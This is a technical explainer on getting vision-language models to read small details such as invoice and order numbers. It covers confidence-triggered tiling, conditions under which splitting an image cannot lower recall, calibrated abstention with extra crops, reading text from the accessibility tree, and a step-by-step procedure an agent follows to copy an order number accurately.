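On Claude, the model's reply was a better guide to when tiles were needed. The agent sends the whole photo and adds tiles only if the model says it can't tell or gives a confidence below 70. Claude usually expresses doubt when a detail is lost, so this rule added tiles for more than 90% of the questions that Claude got right only with them. Overall accuracy was 72.4% for Haiku and 82.9% for Sonnet, within 1.4 points of always tiling, while using 62% to 70% as many image tokens. Replacing tiles with the two-step zoom cut token use to 36% to 39% of that for always tiling and kept accuracy within 3 points.

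On Gemini, the same rule caught only a little over half of such questions, because Gemini gave its other wrong answers confidently. Accuracy was 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than with tiling every time. Vohra and Xu therefore recommend always using the two-step zoom on Gemini. They tested the rule on the same 601 questions in which they found the difference between the vendors, so it still needs testing on new questions, especially ones about text.

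### When splitting an image is safe

Tiles can also make results worse if the software cuts them badly. Shi and colleagues worked out when splitting an image can't lower expected recall, the average share of objects that the model finds. The split has to meet two conditions:

- No view zooms out, so every object spans at least as many tokens in its view as it did in the whole image.
- Neighbouring views overlap by at least one object, so every object appears whole in some view.

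The result also assumes that, on average, the model's recall does not drop when the same content takes up more tokens or when less of the image is shown at the same scale.

For each object, the proof considers a view that contains the whole object. The software could have made that view by cropping the full image and then enlarging the crop. By assumption, neither step lowers the expected number of objects found, so at least as many objects should be found across all the views as in the full image.

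Tiling can lower recall when the first condition isn't met. One common recipe resizes every drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles. On a small drawing of 2,489 by 1,301 pixels, this shrank the symbols from 2.86 tokens wide to 1.40. GPT-5.4 found every symbol when given the whole drawing, but only 75% of them when given the tiles. Tiling that shrank the symbols lowered recall in 19 of the 21 combinations of models and data.

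Without overlap, tile boundaries can split objects. Cutting an image into four non-overlapping tiles split 9% to 19% of Shi and colleagues' targets. With text, the whole string has to stay intact. If a boundary falls after INV-2026-0, the next tile begins with 3952, and a model could return either fragment as a complete number.

For the 4K screenshot, four views of 2,020 by 1,180 pixels with an overlap of 200 pixels would meet both conditions on Claude. An invoice number in such small print is a little over 100 pixels wide, so it fits inside the overlap. Claude receives every view at full size. Together, the views use 4 × 3,139 = 12,556 tokens, about 2.6 times as many as the whole screenshot.

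A splitting rule based on these conditions raised recall significantly in five of the ten combinations of models and data tested. With it, Gemini 3.8 found 90% of the symbols in one set of drawings, up from 62%. The rule used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many tokens as sending the whole image.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the real objects a model finds, and each extra view gives the model another chance to report something that isn't there. Precision rose significantly in six of the ten combinations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Its assumptions can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's models received unusually large images.

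### Looking again without losing the guarantee

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, give a model three choices: answer, abstain or examine the image more closely. They apply this to claims such as "there is a dog in the picture". The software scores each claim by how much the image supports it:

score = average log-probability of the claim's tokens with the image − the same average with a blank image

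A claim that is just as probable with a blank image gets a score near zero. If the score is in a borderline range, the software also scores the claim on five crops and keeps the highest result. It asserts the claim if the final score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The threshold for accepting a claim has to account for the extra views. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing on one view. If the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once across the full image and five crops is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. When Xu and colleagues kept the threshold they had set for the full image alone, the error rate exceeded the permitted level in all 300 trials.

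Their solution is to set the threshold using scores from the complete procedure, crops included. They tested it on 3,000 claims about objects, one per photo, using half to set the threshold and half to check it. This is the share of claims that the open model LLaVA-1.5 could assert under the guarantee:

| Permitted error rate | Answer or abstain | With closer looks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
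| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

Closer looks helped at the two looser limits. They did worse at the 5% limit because the software had to choose among more rules, which required a larger statistical safety margin.

At the 10% level, the guarantee is that at most 10% of the claims the system asserts are false, with 90% confidence in the calibration. It holds only if the new claims come from the same kind of material as the calibration claims. It doesn't apply to any particular claim, and it doesn't limit how many true claims the system withholds. A less strict version asserted 43% of claims at the 10% level, but it exceeded the permitted error rate in 11% of the trials and has no guarantee.

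The researchers tested claims about objects and their positions, not text. To use the method on invoice numbers, a company would need checked readings from similar invoices and a model that reports the probability of a given answer. It would also want an error limit far below 10%. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 90% confidence takes at least 230 accepted readings with no mistakes, and more if the company tries several thresholds.

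### Reading the text behind the screen

An agent working on a screen may not need to read pixels, however small the print, because the software that drew the order number often still stores it as text. The agent can look for the number in the page's code or in the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on screen that exists mainly for screen readers. It can also select the number and copy it to the clipboard.

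A model can still make a mistake when it retypes a number from the accessibility tree, so the agent's program should transfer the string directly. *WeaveBench* (2026) describes an agent that used the clipboard to move a 100-line file into a note-taking app without retyping it. However, the instructions for a phone agent in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) warn that a long press usually selects the wrong text at first, so the agent should check what it has copied.

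Agents generally do best when they have both screenshots and the underlying text. In tests on business software, *EntWorld* (2026) reports that agents did worst with screenshots alone, better with the accessibility tree and best with the two together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, gave agents screenshots, accessibility data and the ability to run code. With this setup, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks. That was nearly 4 points above its official result, at 20% lower cost, though some of the gain may have come from running code. Both studies scored whole tasks, so neither measured how accurately agents copied identifiers.

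Accessibility data is often incomplete. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined Android screens collected for training agents in 2024. Of the elements that needed a written description, 43% had none, and among input controls such as text fields and switches, 73% had none. These gaps matter less for order numbers, because the figures cover elements without visible text, and an element that displays text normally takes its name from that text. A greater problem for copying is that the contents of web pages embedded in an app may be missing from the accessibility tree.

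Wang and colleagues add that custom-drawn content may have no accessible elements, and that a long list may include only the rows the software has already drawn. A scanned invoice may appear in the accessibility tree only as an image. If its PDF has selectable text, that text probably came from OCR and can contain the same errors the agent is trying to avoid. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) gave elements stable identifiers in their simulated hospital and insurance websites, but they note that the real systems typically don't expose them. For such reasons, the main tests in *OS-Omni* (2026) use screenshots alone.

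The data can also differ from what the screen shows. *Tactile* (2026) lists incorrect, stale and off-screen elements among its system's limitations, and calls for checks against OCR and the visible image. For example, an order page's data might still contain the previous customer's number after the display has changed. Wang and colleagues' system confirms that an element is still the same one immediately before acting on it. This prevents the system from clicking a button that has been replaced, but an agent copying a number should also check that it matches the one on screen.

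### Copying an order number

Suppose an agent has to copy a ten-digit order number from a supplier's website into a payment form. The digits are 8 pixels high on a 4K monitor but would be only 5.4 pixels high in the full screenshot Claude receives. The procedure below combines findings from separate studies, so a developer should test it on the screens the agent will use.

1. **Look for the characters.** The agent searches the page's code or accessibility tree for the number beside the label "Order number". If it finds one, it compares it with a crop of the screen. If every digit is legible and matches, the program copies the string directly into the form. If the two conflict, the agent goes to step 4.
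2. **Crop the original screenshot.** If the page holds the number only as a picture, the agent cuts out the number, its label and a small margin. A crop of 700 by 150 pixels costs 150 tokens and keeps the digits at 8 pixels. Ordinary enlargement is fine, but the agent doesn't use an AI upscaler.
3. **Ask for each digit, with a question mark for any that is unreadable.** The prompt doesn't suggest possible numbers. Suppose the model returns 45007?18?2.
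4. **Get a better source.** The agent opens the full-size picture or the original PDF, or refreshes the page if its text was out of date. If the website draws the number as text, setting the browser's zoom to 200% redraws the digits at 16 pixels with real detail, which enlarging the old screenshot can't do. The agent then takes a new crop.
5. **Read the new crop in a separate request.** The model doesn't see its earlier answer. The agent accepts the number only if all ten digits are legible and agree with those it could read before. It then checks any check digit and looks up the order to confirm the supplier and amount. If a check fails, it doesn't keep asking until some number passes.
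6. **Stop if the closer view fails.** Here the only available picture is a small, blurred scan, and the model again returns 45007?18?2. There are 100 numbers that fit, and the agent has no evidence for choosing one. It reports "cannot read", attaches the partial number and the crop, and leaves the field in the payment form empty.
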